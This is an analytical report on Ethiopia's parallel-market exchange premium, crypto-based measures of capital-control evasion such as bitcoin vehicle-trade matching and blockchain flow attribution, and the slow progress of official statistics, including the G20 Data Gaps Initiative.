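TechCabal's *Ethiopian birr hits record low, deepening currency crisis for businesses* and allAfrica's *Ethiopian Birr Hits Record Low On Parallel Market, Widening Forex Gap* both put the same gap at "nearly 40%". Addis Insight's *Ethiopia's Parallel Forex Rate Surges to 174 ETB, Testing Government Reforms* (2025) reported a premium of "over 38%" over a bank rate of 134.45, but the formula gives 29%. The differences between the rates were 37 and 39.6 birr, so the reporters may have read birr as per cent. Dividing by the parallel rate instead gives 21%, which is how much less a birr was worth on the parallel market than at the bank. A percentage published without its formula could be any of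 these.

The choice of official rate matters as much. Addis Insight also found a licensed currency bureau quoting 154.17 birr, which would make the premium only 13%. But few people would pay 174 birr if they could get dollars for 154, so the bureau probably had few dollars to sell. Official rates also leave out charges. According to the IMF's *Fifth Review Under the Extended Credit Facility Arrangement* (2026), Ethiopian banks charge fees of about 4%, and the central bank takes a 2.5% commission. If the same charges applied in July 2025, a legal dollar cost about 146 birr, and the premium was 19%.

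A few months earlier, the IMF economists Gurhy, Lee and Garimella (2025) measured a lower premium, about 17% in early May, in *Potential Drivers of Post-Reform Parallel Market Premium*. They finished their paper in June, before the parallel rate jumped from 160 to 174 birr, so the two figures are compatible. But their account contradicts the allAfrica article's claim that IMF data showed a gap above 25% for most of 2025.

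### A price without a quantity

The parallel-market premium shows what buyers will pay to get round a currency control, given how strictly the government enforces it. Suppose dealers sell $100 million a month at a premium of 10% while the police ignore them. The police then start making arrests, the remaining dealers charge 50%, and sales fall to $20 million. The premium has risen fivefold even though leakage has fallen by four-fifths. If the premium had risen because savers feared a devaluation, sales would probably have grown. An economist who sees only the premium can't tell whether stricter enforcement or stronger demand raised it, and needs separate evidence on how sales respond to it.

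Reinhart and Rogoff compare parallel-market premiums with estimates of misinvoiced exports, and the two often diverge. In the CFA franc zone, a group of African countries whose currency was pegged to the French franc, the premium averaged 0.9%, while misinvoicing averaged 23.8% of exports. In North Africa in the 1980s, the premium averaged 108.6% and misinvoicing 8.3%. Some of the measured misinvoicing may be innocent, but the contrast is large enough to matter.

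Reinhart and Rogoff also combine the two measures into a score for possible leakage, giving each country's episode 1 to 3 points for its premium and 1 to 3 for its misinvoicing. By their thresholds, the averages for the CFA zone and for North Africa in the 1980s would both score 4, one with 3 points for its premium and 1 for its misinvoicing, the other with the reverse.

### Cryptocurrency as a market for access to dollars

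*Crypto as a Marketplace for Capital Flight* (Graf von Luckner, Koepke and Sgherri, 2024) uses a simple model to explain where a premium comes from. Residents can hold local currency, foreign currency or a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency that always trades one for one with foreign currency abroad. The government limits how much foreign currency each person may buy but does not restrict the stablecoin. When some residents come to expect a devaluation, they use up their quotas and try to move the rest of their savings into the stablecoin, which they have to buy from other residents.

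The premium depends on who supplies the last unit. Suppose residents who don't expect a devaluation own stablecoins worth 40 and will sell them at the official rate. Others have unused quotas worth 30 and want a 5% premium for the trouble of buying stablecoins abroad and selling them at home. Exporters who hide money abroad by falsifying invoices can supply any further amount, but want a 20% premium for the cost and risk. The buyers fear a devaluation of well over 20%, so they are willing to pay these premiums.

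| Amount buyers want | Supplier of the last unit | Premium | Part supplied with money newly moved abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Existing stablecoin owners | 0% | 0 |
| 60 | People with unused quotas | 5% | 20 |
| 100 | Exporters with hidden money | 20% | 60 |
| 150 | Exporters with hidden money | 20% | 110 |

The outflow nearly doubles between the last two rows, but the premium stays at 20%. If stricter customs checks raised the exporters' price to 35%, the premium would rise to 35% even if nobody had become more worried about the currency. Graf von Luckner and colleagues accept that the premium reflects both the demand for foreign currency and the tightness of controls. They still consider it more informative than the volume of cryptocurrency trading, because residents can trade existing coins among themselves without any money leaving the country.

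In their account, cryptocurrency is mostly not a new way of getting money out. They compare buying it from another resident to buying the key to a locker in a foreign bank, since the contents are already abroad. Cryptocurrency exchanges make false invoicing more profitable by giving exporters with hidden dollars a place to find savers who want them. Mining bitcoin can be a new channel, however, because a miner can buy imported energy at the official exchange rate, often with a subsidy, and turn it into an asset that sells for dollars.

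The price data broadly fit the model. In the euro area, Brazil, Mexico and Türkiye, where money could cross the border fairly freely, bitcoin cost almost the same as in the United States. This was true in Türkiye even during financial stress, so a premium near zero doesn't mean a currency is safe. In Argentina, a premium appeared after the government brought back controls in 2019. In Ukraine, it surged after Russia invaded in 2022, and when the central bank later devalued, it chose a rate close to the one bitcoin prices already implied.

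These are case studies, and the paper leaves a systematic test of the link between premiums, controls and economic conditions to future research. It also cites economists who attribute differences in bitcoin prices to risk, regulation or public distrust. Those factors may account for some of a premium's level, but they explain less well why it would jump in the month that controls tighten.

### Three sources of data

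The longest series of parallel rates comes from Reinhart and Rogoff, who collected monthly rates for 153 countries from 1946 to 2001, mostly from *Pick's Currency Yearbook* and similar guides to black markets. They used month-end quotes, so a two-week spike may not appear. Ilzetzki, Reinhart and Rogoff's later *Exchange Arrangements Entering the Twenty-First Century* covers exchange rate arrangements in 194 countries and territories up to 2016. Carmen Reinhart offers the official and parallel rates in a single spreadsheet, *Exchange Rates (Official and Parallel)*. It has no schedule for updates, so it is useful for studying past crises but not for detecting new ones.

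The World Bank publishes monthly exchange rate estimates for individual marketplaces, mainly in poor or unstable countries. Surveyors collect rates locally, and the Bank uses machine learning to fill the gaps. The January 2026 version of Andrée's *Monthly currency exchange rate estimates by market* (2024) covered 2,607 markets in 36 countries from 2007 onwards. Updates can be quick, and a file for the Gambia dated 18 May 2026 included estimates up to the start of that month. But surveyors are most likely to miss a market during fighting or a currency panic, which is when a model trained on calmer months is least reliable.

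Graf von Luckner and colleagues compiled the third source, which the IMF distributes as *Crypto-based Parallel Exchange Rates*. It infers an exchange rate from two bitcoin prices:

implied rate = local bitcoin price in local currency ÷ US bitcoin price in dollars

If a bitcoin costs 12 million pesos locally and $100,000 in the United States, the implied rate is 120 pesos per dollar. If the official rate is 100, the premium is 20%. The team averages daily closing prices from several exchanges, giving more weight to exchanges with more trade. Its paper charts 30 economies with continuous data from January 2020. Anyone can calculate the premium the same day, but the team promises only periodic updates to its dataset.

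### Do premiums predict devaluations?

Reinhart and Rogoff tested whether the parallel exchange rate predicted crashes in the official rate. They defined a mild crash as a monthly fall of at least 12.5% that was also at least 10 percentage points worse than the previous month's change. For each developing country, they estimated how the chance of a crash varied with the parallel market one to six months earlier. The relationship was positive in 97% of countries and statistically significant in 81%.

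The paper describes its predictor as the premium, but the notes to its results define it as the change in the parallel rate over twelve months. The two can differ greatly, since a country whose premium has stood at 80% for years may have a stable parallel rate. The choice of lag also varied by country, which makes a good fit easier to find.

A significant relationship can still produce many false alarms. In a hypothetical country with five crashes in 600 months, a warning sign might appear before four of the crashes and also in 60 months that no crash follows. A crash would be far more likely after a warning than without one, yet only 4 of the 64 warnings, or about 6%, would be right. The percentages that Reinhart and Rogoff report don't show how often false alarms occurred. Myanmar's premium was above 700% at the start of 2003, but the government kept its official rate until 2012.

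Ethiopia's premium was also a poor guide to timing. It had been rising since 2013 and had passed 100% by November 2023, but the government did not float the birr until July 2024. The premium also gave little warning of the shortage of reserves. According to Gurhy and colleagues, reserves fell below one month's imports in November 2021, about a year before the premium began to rise sharply.

Ethiopia had a false alarm in August 2025. Addis Fortune reported that speculation that the official price of a dollar would double in September had greatly increased demand in the parallel market. Even the parallel rate implied a rise of only about a quarter. The official price rose 8%, from 135.5 birr at the start of July to 146.4 at the end of September, according to official data reported by Finance in Africa.

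The table shows that the parallel rate did better over a longer period. The January figures come from UNDP's *Ethiopia* (2026) and the August ones from allAfrica's *Ethiopia's Birr Hits Record Low Despite Billions Spent to Support Currency* (2026).

| | Official rate | Parallel rate | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 137 | 174 | 27% |
| January 2026 | 151 | above 180 | above 19% |
| August 2026 | nearly 162 | about 180 | 11% |

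The premium shrank mainly because the official rate moved towards the parallel one, which barely changed. (The August article, citing Bloomberg, put the premium at "roughly 15%", which again doesn't match the rates it gives.) More than a year later, the official rate still had not reached 174. *Ethiopia's Birr Holds Near 160 per Dollar* (The Rio Times, 2026) gives a rate of 159.70 at the central bank's auction of 27 October 2026. The parallel rate correctly indicated the direction in which the official rate would move but overstated how far.

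Ethiopia's parallel-market premium did not signal a loss of reserves. The premium had mostly been between 10% and 20% since October, but the IMF expected the country's reserves to grow from $4.4 billion to $5.9 billion in the fiscal year to July 2026.

### Premiums that survive reform

When a government abandons an unrealistic official rate, the parallel-market premium usually collapses. Ethiopia's was close to zero by early September 2024, about six weeks after the float, but was back at around 16% by late October. Gurhy and colleagues compared Ethiopia with three other African countries that had made large exchange rate adjustments.

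| | Premium six months after the adjustment | Share of capital transactions still regulated |
|---|---|---|
| Angola | 48% | About 70–80% |
| Ethiopia | 12.4% | About 70–80% |
| Nigeria | 0.3% | About 10–20% |
| Egypt | 0.2% | About 10–20% |

Angola's premium was still 44% after 21 months and 15% after 34, while Egypt's stayed below 1% for the 11 months on record. Savers in Angola and Ethiopia still needed the parallel market to move money abroad, whatever the official rate. Four countries are too few to prove that capital controls caused the difference, especially since Angola's initial devaluation was smaller. Gurhy and colleagues also blame low returns on savings in birr and weak competition among Ethiopian banks, the largest of which holds about half of all bank assets.

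The IMF's 2026 review adds causes of the premium that have little to do with savers. High import taxes encourage smuggling, and smugglers can't ask a bank for dollars. Ethiopia's central bank also pays miners 5% to 15% more than the world price for gold. If it pays 10% extra, gold worth a dollar abroad earns a miner 10% more birr than a dollar would at the official rate. The miner gains from smuggling the gold out and selling the dollars privately only if the buyer pays at least that much, so the subsidy may help keep the premium up.

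Premiums can also fall for reasons unrelated to policy. Ethiopia's premium was about 11% in late May 2026, down from earlier levels. The IMF suggests that currency reforms and dollar auctions may have helped, but so may the war in the Middle East. Small traders had been buying dollars in the parallel market to pay for consumer goods in the Gulf, and the war stopped them from flying there.

### Thin markets and managed rates

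A street rate is usually a dealer's quote. It may apply only to a few hundred dollars, and it doesn't show whether anyone traded at that price. The trade is often illegal, so dealers keep no public records. Graf von Luckner and colleagues consider cash rates easy to manipulate. A dealer who holds a lot of dollars gains if a website reports a higher price.

Governments also have reason to interfere with the publication of parallel rates. In September 2021, abokiFX, a website that published street rates for the Nigerian naira, stopped doing so after the central bank accused its owner of manipulating the currency. Stopping publication removes evidence of a premium but does not reduce demand for dollars.

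Bitcoin prices are harder to manipulate if several busy exchanges quote them. In a thin market, one large order or a problem at a single exchange can create a price gap unrelated to capital controls. Graf von Luckner and colleagues had to use offers between individuals for Egypt, where the law bans centralised exchanges, and they regard the data after mid-2023 as uninformative because trading dried up. They also find that countries with strict capital controls are often the ones that ban cryptocurrency, so the indicator is likely to be least reliable in many of the countries where it would be useful.

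The official rate used to calculate the premium also needs checking. On 19 May 2026 Ethiopian banks bid for $1.06 billion at a central bank auction of $500 million. Their bids ranged only from 157.30 to 160.91 birr per dollar, although a premium of 11% implies a parallel rate of about 177. The IMF notes that banks cluster their bids and may be colluding, so even an auction rate may not reflect a competitive price. The central bank sold $2.5 billion at 14 auctions in the first 11 months of that fiscal year. Such sales can narrow the premium while the central bank has dollars to spare, even if the underlying shortage remains.

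In May 2026 the parallel-market premium became one of the indicators that will be used to time Ethiopia's remaining currency reforms. Officials can lower it by removing restrictions, but also by selling more reserves or pressuring dealers, so a fall in the premium will be weaker evidence of successful reform than before.

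## Cryptocurrency volumes as a gauge of capital-control evasion

A parallel premium doesn't show how much money evades currency controls, so some economists have tried to estimate the amount from records of bitcoin trades. Total trading volume is a poor guide because much of it may be speculation. They look instead for patterns that speculators would be unlikely to produce.

One such pattern is the vehicle trade, in which someone buys bitcoin with one currency and soon sells the same amount for another. Suppose an Argentine wants to turn pesos in a Buenos Aires account into dollars in a Miami account. She buys bitcoin with pesos, probably from another Argentine, and sells it to an American who pays dollars into the Miami account. Because no bank exchanged pesos for dollars, none had to apply Argentina's currency limits.

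### Matching trades by size

Graf von Luckner, Reinhart and Rogoff (2021), in *Decrypting New Age International Capital Flows*, looked for vehicle trades on LocalBitcoins, a Finnish exchange where users traded directly with one another. Buyers paid outside the platform, for example by bank transfer, and LocalBitcoins held the seller's bitcoin until both sides confirmed the payment. It published the time, size, price and currency of every trade, but nothing that identified the traders.

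LocalBitcoins recorded the size of trades to eight decimal places, so two trades of identical size close together are probably two halves of one transfer. A round sum in dollars usually becomes an odd amount of bitcoin, and because the price keeps moving, another person who spends the same sum a few minutes later will get a different amount. On 15 March 2021, for example, someone used dollars to buy 0.01157996 bitcoin, worth $700.00 at the recorded price, and 46 minutes later exactly the same amount sold for Venezuelan bolívars.

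Some sizes are common, however, such as 0.001 bitcoin, and these will often match by accident. For each trade, the team calculates the chance that an unrelated trade of the same size would occur within five hours:

chance = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Here p is the share of all trades that have that size, and N is the number of trades in the five hours. A later version of the paper, Graf von Luckner, Reinhart and Rogoff (2023), gives the example of 0.0020216 bitcoin, which traded for dollars and then, 51 minutes later, for bolívars. That size made up 0.0000763 of trades, and N was 4,083, so the chance of an accidental match was about 27%. The team discards any match with a chance of 5% or more, so it excludes this one, which may still have been a real transfer. With the same N, a match passes only if its size accounts for fewer than about one trade in 80,000.

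Some accidental matches will still pass. If 1 million trades each have a 1% chance of an accidental match, about 10,000 will match by accident. If 100,000 trades match in total, a tenth of the matches are probably accidental. The team therefore adds up the chances for every trade of a sufficiently rare size, whether or not it found a match, and subtracts the total from its estimate. To check this correction, the team ran the algorithm on randomly drawn trades, which contain no vehicle trades. About 1% of them matched, and the correction reduced the estimate to roughly zero.

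The five-hour limit relies on people who only want to move money selling quickly because bitcoin's price is volatile. A longer window catches slower transfers but makes accidental matches more likely, so more sizes fail the 5% test. In the 2023 version, the estimated share of vehicle trades is 10.8% with a two-hour window, 11.1% with a five-hour window and 6.5% with a 24-hour window.

### What the algorithm found

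| | 2021 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges | LocalBitcoins | LocalBitcoins and Paxful |
| Period | March 2017 to July 2021 | March 2017 to May 2022 |
| All trades | 45.5 million | 128.5 million |
| Trades with a match | 4.8 million | 17.9 million |
| Matches that pass the 5% test | 3.9 million | 16.6 million |
| Expected accidental matches | 0.5 million | 1.1 million |
| Vehicle trades as a share of all trades | 7.4% | 11.1% |
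| Share of vehicle trades that involve two currencies | 17% | 13% |

The two headline shares are not quite comparable because the 2021 figure comes from subtracting the expected accidental matches once and the 2023 figure from subtracting them twice. Subtracting once in both versions gives 7.4% and 12.0%, and subtracting twice gives 6.3% and 11.1%, so vehicle trades are a substantial minority either way.

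The first version identified small sums. Vehicle trades made up 3.8% of the $11.0 billion traded on LocalBitcoins, and about a fifth of their value, roughly $84 million in more than four years, moved between currencies.

In the 2023 version, the estimated international share rose from about a fifth to nearly nine-tenths, mainly because Graf von Luckner and colleagues could better identify international trades. The first version counted a vehicle trade as international only if it involved two currencies. Paxful, the exchange added in 2023, also recorded each trader's country. Just over half of all vehicle trades used dollars on both sides, so the first version's rule would not have counted them as international. The largest group of these, 35%, linked someone in the United States with someone in Nigeria.

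The nine-tenths figure assumes that LocalBitcoins users were as international as Paxful's. Paxful's documentation also doesn't specify whether "country" meant a trader's origin, residence or internet connection. Even so, the Nigerian example shows that relying on currency alone can badly understate international transfers.

The algorithm also misses many vehicle trades. A migrant may buy bitcoin on a cheaper exchange and use LocalBitcoins only to sell it, or may sell it in two parts. A slow bank payment can delay the second trade beyond five hours.

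A Venezuelan power cut in March 2019 suggests that these omissions are large. The first version had identified 7.5% of trades in Peruvian soles as vehicle trades, and 38% of those involved bolívars. If the algorithm had found every vehicle trade, losing the Venezuelan market should have cut trade in soles by about 3%. It fell by 65%, although Peru still had electricity. Graf von Luckner and colleagues treat this as evidence that their estimates are minimums. The loss of Venezuelan traders may also have made the Peruvian market too thin for other people to use, so the true share isn't necessarily 20 times higher.

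### Assigning flows to countries

LocalBitcoins trades were "off-chain", meaning they changed the exchange's own books but not the blockchain, bitcoin's public ledger. Transfers between exchanges normally appear on the blockchain, which records amounts and addresses but not names, countries or ordinary currencies. *A Primer on Bitcoin Cross-Border Flows*, an IMF paper by Cerutti, Chen and Hengge (2024), compares three ways of working out where the money went.

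| Method | Evidence of location | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Peer-to-peer records | The currency of each trade | People in many countries use dollars |
| Web traffic | The countries from which people visit each exchange's website | Users can disguise their location |
| Known addresses | The country to which an exchange belongs | Large exchanges serve the whole world |

For the first method, Cerutti and colleagues applied the vehicle-trade algorithm to LocalBitcoins data up to February 2023. They found 2.1 million matched pairs, but only about 9% involved two currencies, roughly half the share in the 2021 study of the same exchange. They estimated the rate of accidental matches at 0.9%. This is probably too low because they averaged the chance of an accidental match over only the trades that matched, rather than all the trades that could have matched.

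The second method comes from Chainalysis, a company that sells blockchain data. Suppose 100 bitcoin move from one exchange to another. The first exchange gets 70% of its web visits from country X and 30% from country Y, and the second gets half from X and half from Z. Chainalysis would divide the transfer as follows:

- 35 bitcoin from X to X
- 35 bitcoin from X to Z
- 15 bitcoin from Y to X
- 15 bitcoin from Y to Z

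By this estimate, 65 of the 100 bitcoin crossed a border. But one rich customer in Y may have sent all 100 to Z. The method assumes that customers in different countries make transfers of similar size and don't hide their location with a virtual private network. People evading capital controls have more reason than most to hide their location, so the method may be least accurate for their transfers.

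The web-traffic method is also poor at showing whether a country has a net outflow of money. The correlation between estimated inflows and outflows is 0.82 across individual exchanges but 0.99 across countries. Actual inflows and outflows may well be similar, but applying the same web-traffic shares to both makes them look more similar than they are.

For the third method, Cerutti and colleagues used WalletExplorer, a website that lists addresses belonging to exchanges, to identify about 5% of the addresses in their data. They measured flows between exchanges but did not assign them to countries, because many exchanges register in places with favorable rules and serve customers elsewhere.

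The country estimates vary widely. In the Chainalysis data, the Seychelles had the largest inflows relative to GDP in 2019–2022, at 2.5%, but many exchanges are registered there, so this may reflect little of residents' own bitcoin use. Venezuela came second with 0.8%. For the LocalBitcoins data, the paper also gives Venezuela 0.8% in its text, but its charts show about 1.7%. If the charts are right, LocalBitcoins, a single small exchange, carried more money into Venezuela, relative to GDP, than Chainalysis found across many exchanges.

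The methods give different results partly because they cover different people. At a bitcoin price of $10,000, the average transfer in the blockchain data was worth about $133,000, and the average matched trade on LocalBitcoins was worth $178. The Chainalysis flows grew when investors in financial markets were nervous or when sentiment about cryptocurrency improved, while the LocalBitcoins flows responded to neither.

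Outflows through LocalBitcoins rose with the premium on bitcoin, which Cerutti and colleagues interpret as a sign that people were avoiding capital controls, but the evidence is thin. A one-standard-deviation increase in the premium was associated with a rise in outflows of only 0.002 standard deviations. The premium was also based on the prices of LocalBitcoins trades, so the two series are not independent. When the team measured flows in bitcoin instead of dollars, the link disappeared from the LocalBitcoins data and appeared in the Chainalysis data.

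### Bitcoin leaving Chinese exchanges

Assigning exchanges to countries is easier if the question concerns only one country. Hu, Lee and Putniņš (2020), in *Capital Flight*, used WalletExplorer's addresses to sort exchanges into Chinese and foreign, and tracked bitcoin moving between the two groups from September 2011 to February 2018. At the time, individuals in China could buy no more than $50,000 of foreign currency a year.

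Because one person can have many bitcoin addresses, the team assumed that addresses spending money in the same transaction had the same owner. It then calculated each user's net dealings for each day. It counted users as moving capital out of China if they withdrew more bitcoin from Chinese exchanges than they deposited, and deposited more at foreign exchanges than they withdrew.

By this measure, capital flight made up almost a third of the Chinese exchanges' net volume when measured in bitcoin, and 28%, or $4.6 billion, when measured in dollars. The bitcoin figures are not entirely consistent, because the paper also gives totals of 8.78 million bitcoin for capital flight and 32.18 million overall, which implies 27%. The same coin can leave China many times, so these figures don't support Hu and colleagues' further claim that almost half of all bitcoin in existence had been used to evade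 controls.

Netting each user's dealings over a month instead of a day raises the share in dollars to 38%. Including bitcoin that one user bought in China and passed to another, who sold it abroad, adds about $1.5 billion to the daily estimate.

This group's trades do not fit arbitrage, which means profiting from a difference in price between two markets. When bitcoin was more expensive in China than abroad, an arbitrageur would have bought it abroad and sold it in China. These users bought it in China and sold it abroad, and did so more when the Chinese price was relatively high. They lost about 0.7% of the amount they moved, which makes sense if they were paying to get around the controls. Their trades also increased when a newspaper-based index of uncertainty about Chinese economic policy rose.

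Hu and colleagues also considered whether the users were criminals moving illegal earnings. A model from earlier research attributed 52% of the capital-flight trades to probable illegal users. That share was lower than for most other groups, but it is too high to support the paper's conclusion that the trades were "not for illegal purposes".

A more basic difficulty is that the blockchain shows bitcoin arriving at an exchange outside China but not what the owner did with it next. The owner may have sold it for dollars, used it to buy another cryptocurrency, or left it there. Only the sale for dollars would complete the conversion of yuan into foreign currency that the study set out to measure, though in every case the owner has moved an asset out of China.

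The "almost a third" figure is a share of a total that excludes speculators who bought and sold inside an exchange without withdrawing any bitcoin, because the blockchain doesn't record those trades. The known addresses accounted for only 12% of the volume that exchanges reported. The $4.6 billion, spread over more than six years, was also a small part of the money leaving China. Estimates of foreign investment disguised as Chinese tourist spending start at $100 billion for 2015 alone.

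### Remittances, saving and speculation

Even a correctly identified transfer may not be capital flight. Many of the vehicle trades on LocalBitcoins and Paxful were probably remittances from migrants in the United States or Colombia to relatives in Nigeria or Venezuela. The $700 that became bolívars looks like one. In *Bitcoin and Shadow Exchange Rates*, Niu and Kantorovitch (2024) find that in currencies with strict controls, the premium on bitcoin rises by almost as much as the cost of sending remittances by ordinary means. This suggests that people use bitcoin as a substitute for money-transfer companies.

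The same trade can be a remittance for one party and capital flight for the other. The person who bought the migrant's bitcoin with bolívars now held bitcoin worth $700 outside the Venezuelan banking system. If the migrant had sent the money through a bank, those dollars might have reached the central bank. The trade data can't show whether the buyer wanted to save in a safer asset, pay a foreign supplier or bet on the price of bitcoin.

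The algorithm omits purchases by savers who keep their bitcoin, because they never make the second trade. Raw volume includes these purchases, along with all the speculation. In Argentina, the number of bitcoin trades in pesos rose together with the parallel premium after the government tightened controls in 2019. Graf von Luckner and colleagues consider this consistent with evasion, but people who expected the peso to fall could also have bought bitcoin just to hold it.

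Many vehicle trades don't involve a second currency. In the 2021 version, about 90% of the vehicle-trade volume that began in Russian roubles also ended in roubles, and the figure for yuan was 84%. Some of these trades may have been private payments within the country. Others may have been wash trades, in which people trade with themselves to make a market look busy. Excluding same-currency trades removes most of that problem but also removes the dollar transfers between the United States and Nigeria.

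### When users change exchanges

LocalBitcoins handled about $200 million of trades a week at its peak in 2018, according to Niu and Kantorovitch. Weekly volume had fallen to about $40 million by mid-2021 and to between $5.5 million and $7.5 million by early 2023. The exchange stopped trading on 9 February 2023. Anyone using its volume to gauge evasion would have concluded that evasion had fallen by more than 96%.

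A better explanation is that users went elsewhere. Cerutti and colleagues list LocalBitcoins' high fees, stricter European rules against money laundering and the growing popularity of stablecoins as possible reasons for its closure. The Chinese data have a similar break. The capital-flight trades almost disappeared after March 2017, when people expected the government to shut the country's bitcoin exchanges, but demand for foreign assets may have continued.

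An increase in evasion can reduce volume on a single exchange. Graf von Luckner and colleagues observed that when new controls raise demand for cryptocurrency, cheaper competitors often open and take business from LocalBitcoins. Fieldwork by one of the researchers suggested that by 2021 stablecoins had replaced bitcoin as the main cryptocurrency for evading controls in Lebanon.

Stablecoins are harder to track by matching trades, because the algorithm relies on unusual trade sizes and quick resale, and a steady price removes both. Someone who spends $700 on bitcoin gets an odd amount such as 0.01157996, but everyone who spends $700 on a dollar stablecoin gets about 700 units. If one trade in 1,000 were for exactly 700 units, the chance of an accidental match among 4,083 trades in five hours would be 98%. The owner also has little reason to sell within five hours, since the coin should be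 worth the same next week.

Graf von Luckner and colleagues thought in 2021 that the method might still work for Tether, the leading stablecoin, because its issuer divides it to eight decimal places and its price moves a little. That would help only if people traded in odd amounts. The web-traffic and known-address methods don't depend on trade size, so they are easier to apply to stablecoins, but locating users with them is as hard as it is for bitcoin. These methods also can't distinguish a family saving in digital dollars from one sending money abroad if both withdraw stablecoins from an exchange.

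Traders can also avoid detection deliberately. The 2023 version acknowledges that they might split their transactions if regulators adopted the algorithm. Someone who bought 0.01157996 bitcoin could sell 0.006 in one trade and the rest in another, so neither sale would match the purchase.

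## Why official statistics lag financial innovation

LocalBitcoins had grown, declined and closed before the G20 economies began a trial collection of official data on crypto assets in July 2025. A new financial activity usually goes through several stages before it appears in official statistics, and each stage can take years.

### From a new activity to a first figure

Statisticians first have to notice a new activity. Their registers, surveys and forms are designed for activities they already know about, so they may count a new one under an old heading, as Chinese statisticians did when they recorded foreign insurance policies as tourism. They often find out what is missing only when there is a crisis.

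Statisticians then have to agree on a definition. Without one, countries may report different things under the same name, which is partly why estimates of private credit differ so widely.

An authority also needs the legal power to demand the data, and a reporting duty created for another purpose may not be enough. In March 2024 Argentina passed an anti-money-laundering law that created a compulsory register of companies dealing in crypto assets. These companies now report to the securities regulator, but their reports omit the information statisticians need, according to the IMF's *G20 Data Gaps Initiative* (2025), a progress report on an international programme to fill such gaps.

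Building the systems can take even longer. In 2015 the Financial Stability Board (FSB) recommended collecting monthly national data on securities financing (short-term lending secured by bonds or shares, such as repos). It launched the collection in January 2019. By May 2025 Japan and Mexico were reporting on all securities financing markets, and Australia and Canada on repos only. FSB (2025), a workplan for improving data on non-banks, attributes the slow progress to confidentiality laws, IT systems and missing data.

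Once the data arrive, analysts have to clean them, which may mean dropping records of trades that lack a code identifying the firm or the security. Late returns and corrections can delay publication further. For household income accounts, the G20 programme allows 18 months after the end of the period. South Korea and the European Union missed that limit, so the IMF moved them from "data gap closed" back to "being addressed".

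These stages can overlap. The IMF encourages countries to publish experimental estimates before their methods are complete. Users get a figure sooner, but they should expect larger revisions.

### Seventeen years between manuals

Definitions take especially long when they have to go into the international manuals. Countries follow the System of National Accounts when they compile GDP and national balance sheets, and its 2008 edition was current until 2025. Bitcoin started operating in January 2009, so the 2008 edition had no category designed for it.

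Bitcoin is hard to classify because a financial asset is normally a claim on somebody. A bank deposit is the depositor's asset and the bank's liability, but nobody owes anything to the owner of a bitcoin. The 2025 System of National Accounts and the IMF's new manual on international accounts therefore classify bitcoin as a non-produced non-financial asset, a class that also includes land. A stablecoin whose issuer promises to redeem it is a financial asset.

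The distinction affects estimates of capital flight. Suppose a company borrows 100 abroad and uses the money to buy bitcoin from a foreigner. If statisticians miss the purchase, it appears as −100 in net errors and omissions, and the "hot money" measure counts 100 of capital flight. If they record it under the new rules, it goes into the capital account, and both the errors and hot money are zero. A recorded purchase of a foreign stablecoin would still count as hot money if statisticians classed it as a short-term asset. The World Bank's residual would be 100 in every case, because it starts from the increase in debt and does not subtract either purchase.

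To produce data under the new manual, countries still have to find out who owns the coins. Most are not expected to adopt the new standards until around 2029 or 2030, about 20 years after bitcoin launched.

### The G20 Data Gaps Initiative

The main international attempt to shorten these delays began after the 2008 financial crisis. In 2009 the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors endorsed 20 recommendations for filling data gaps the crisis had revealed, according to the IMF's *G20 Data Gaps Initiative* page. A second phase, with 20 new or revised recommendations, ran from 2015 to the end of 2021. When it ended, some participants still lacked complete data on subjects including securities financing, international banking and the cross-border exposures of non-bank companies.

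The third phase has 14 recommendations, on climate change, the distribution of household income and wealth, financial technology, and access to private and administrative data. Countries began carrying them out in 2023 and are due to finish in 2027. Participation is voluntary, and a government can decide that a subject isn't a priority.

Two of the recommendations concern activities that often take place outside banking rules. One covers fintech credit, which is lending arranged electronically by firms other than banks. The initiative asks countries for the amount outstanding and the flow of new loans, which they can take from credit registers, surveys or supervisors' records. The other covers digital money, which includes central bank digital currencies, stablecoins and other crypto assets. Here it asks countries for quarterly figures on how much issuers have created and who holds it.

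The table shows how far the 25 participants had progressed by August 2025. They include the European Union and some of its members.

| | Fintech credit | Digital money |
|---|---|---|
| Readiness of the methods | High | High |
| Data gap closed | 2 | 0 |
| Gap being addressed | 15 | 17 |
| Not an immediate priority | 6 | 8 |
| Not material for the economy | 2 | 0 |

A "high" rating means that a method, a reporting template and possible data sources exist, but a particular country may still lack the data. "Being addressed" includes even governments that only plan to start a programme. When an economy did not answer the survey, the IMF used the assessment of the international team responsible for the relevant recommendation. Of the 17 economies working on digital money, 16 were aiming for a reduced "second-best" target.

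No economy had closed the gap in digital money, but the trial collection had begun only on 15 July and was to run until 15 November, with results expected in 2026. By contrast, 14 economies had closed the gap in energy accounts, which had established methods before the third phase began. Economies also told the IMF about obstacles that good methods don't remove: they couldn't get timely private or regulatory data, agencies had not signed the agreements needed to share records, and they were short of staff and money.

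The digital money templates may also miss some of the activity most relevant to leakage. The holdings template collects data from resident companies that store or trade crypto assets for customers. If an Argentine saver keeps coins on a foreign exchange or in a private wallet, no Argentine company may have anything to report. Shares that French residents keep at Swiss banks go unrecorded for the same reason. Countries can supplement the reports with household surveys and blockchain data, but savers may not answer honestly, and a blockchain does not show where an owner lives. Argentina, which has had strict currency controls, classed digital money as not an immediate priority.

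The future of the initiative is uncertain. The IMF's *The Third Phase of the G20 Data Gaps Initiative (DGI-3) Delivers Insights* (2025) promised annual reports and a global conference in June 2026. The 2025 report, released that November, still appears to be the latest. G20 finance ministers acknowledged the initiative's progress in October 2025, but neither the April statement (US Treasury's *Chair’s Statement of the United States G20 Presidency* (2026)) nor the September statement (US Treasury's *G20 Chair’s Statement* (2026)) mentioned it under the American presidency in 2026.

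The September statement welcomed a "streamlining" of the finance ministers' agenda, which the advocacy group Third World Network reads as a euphemism for narrowing it to American priorities. Ministers still asked the IMF and the OECD for better data on global imbalances and said they were awaiting the FSB's findings on sources of stablecoin data. The FSB published a report on the cross-border risks and monitoring of global stablecoins on 12 October, the same day as Bailey's *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (2026). The omission of the Data Gaps Initiative from two statements is weak evidence that it has lost support, but the programme is voluntary and depends on governments continuing to treat it as important.

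### The Nonbank Data Task Force

The FSB took a narrower approach in July 2025, when it published the workplan of its Nonbank Data Task Force, chaired by Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England and chair of the FSB. The task force distinguishes between data that nobody reports, poor-quality data, data that authorities have but don't fully use, and data that one authority cannot share with another.

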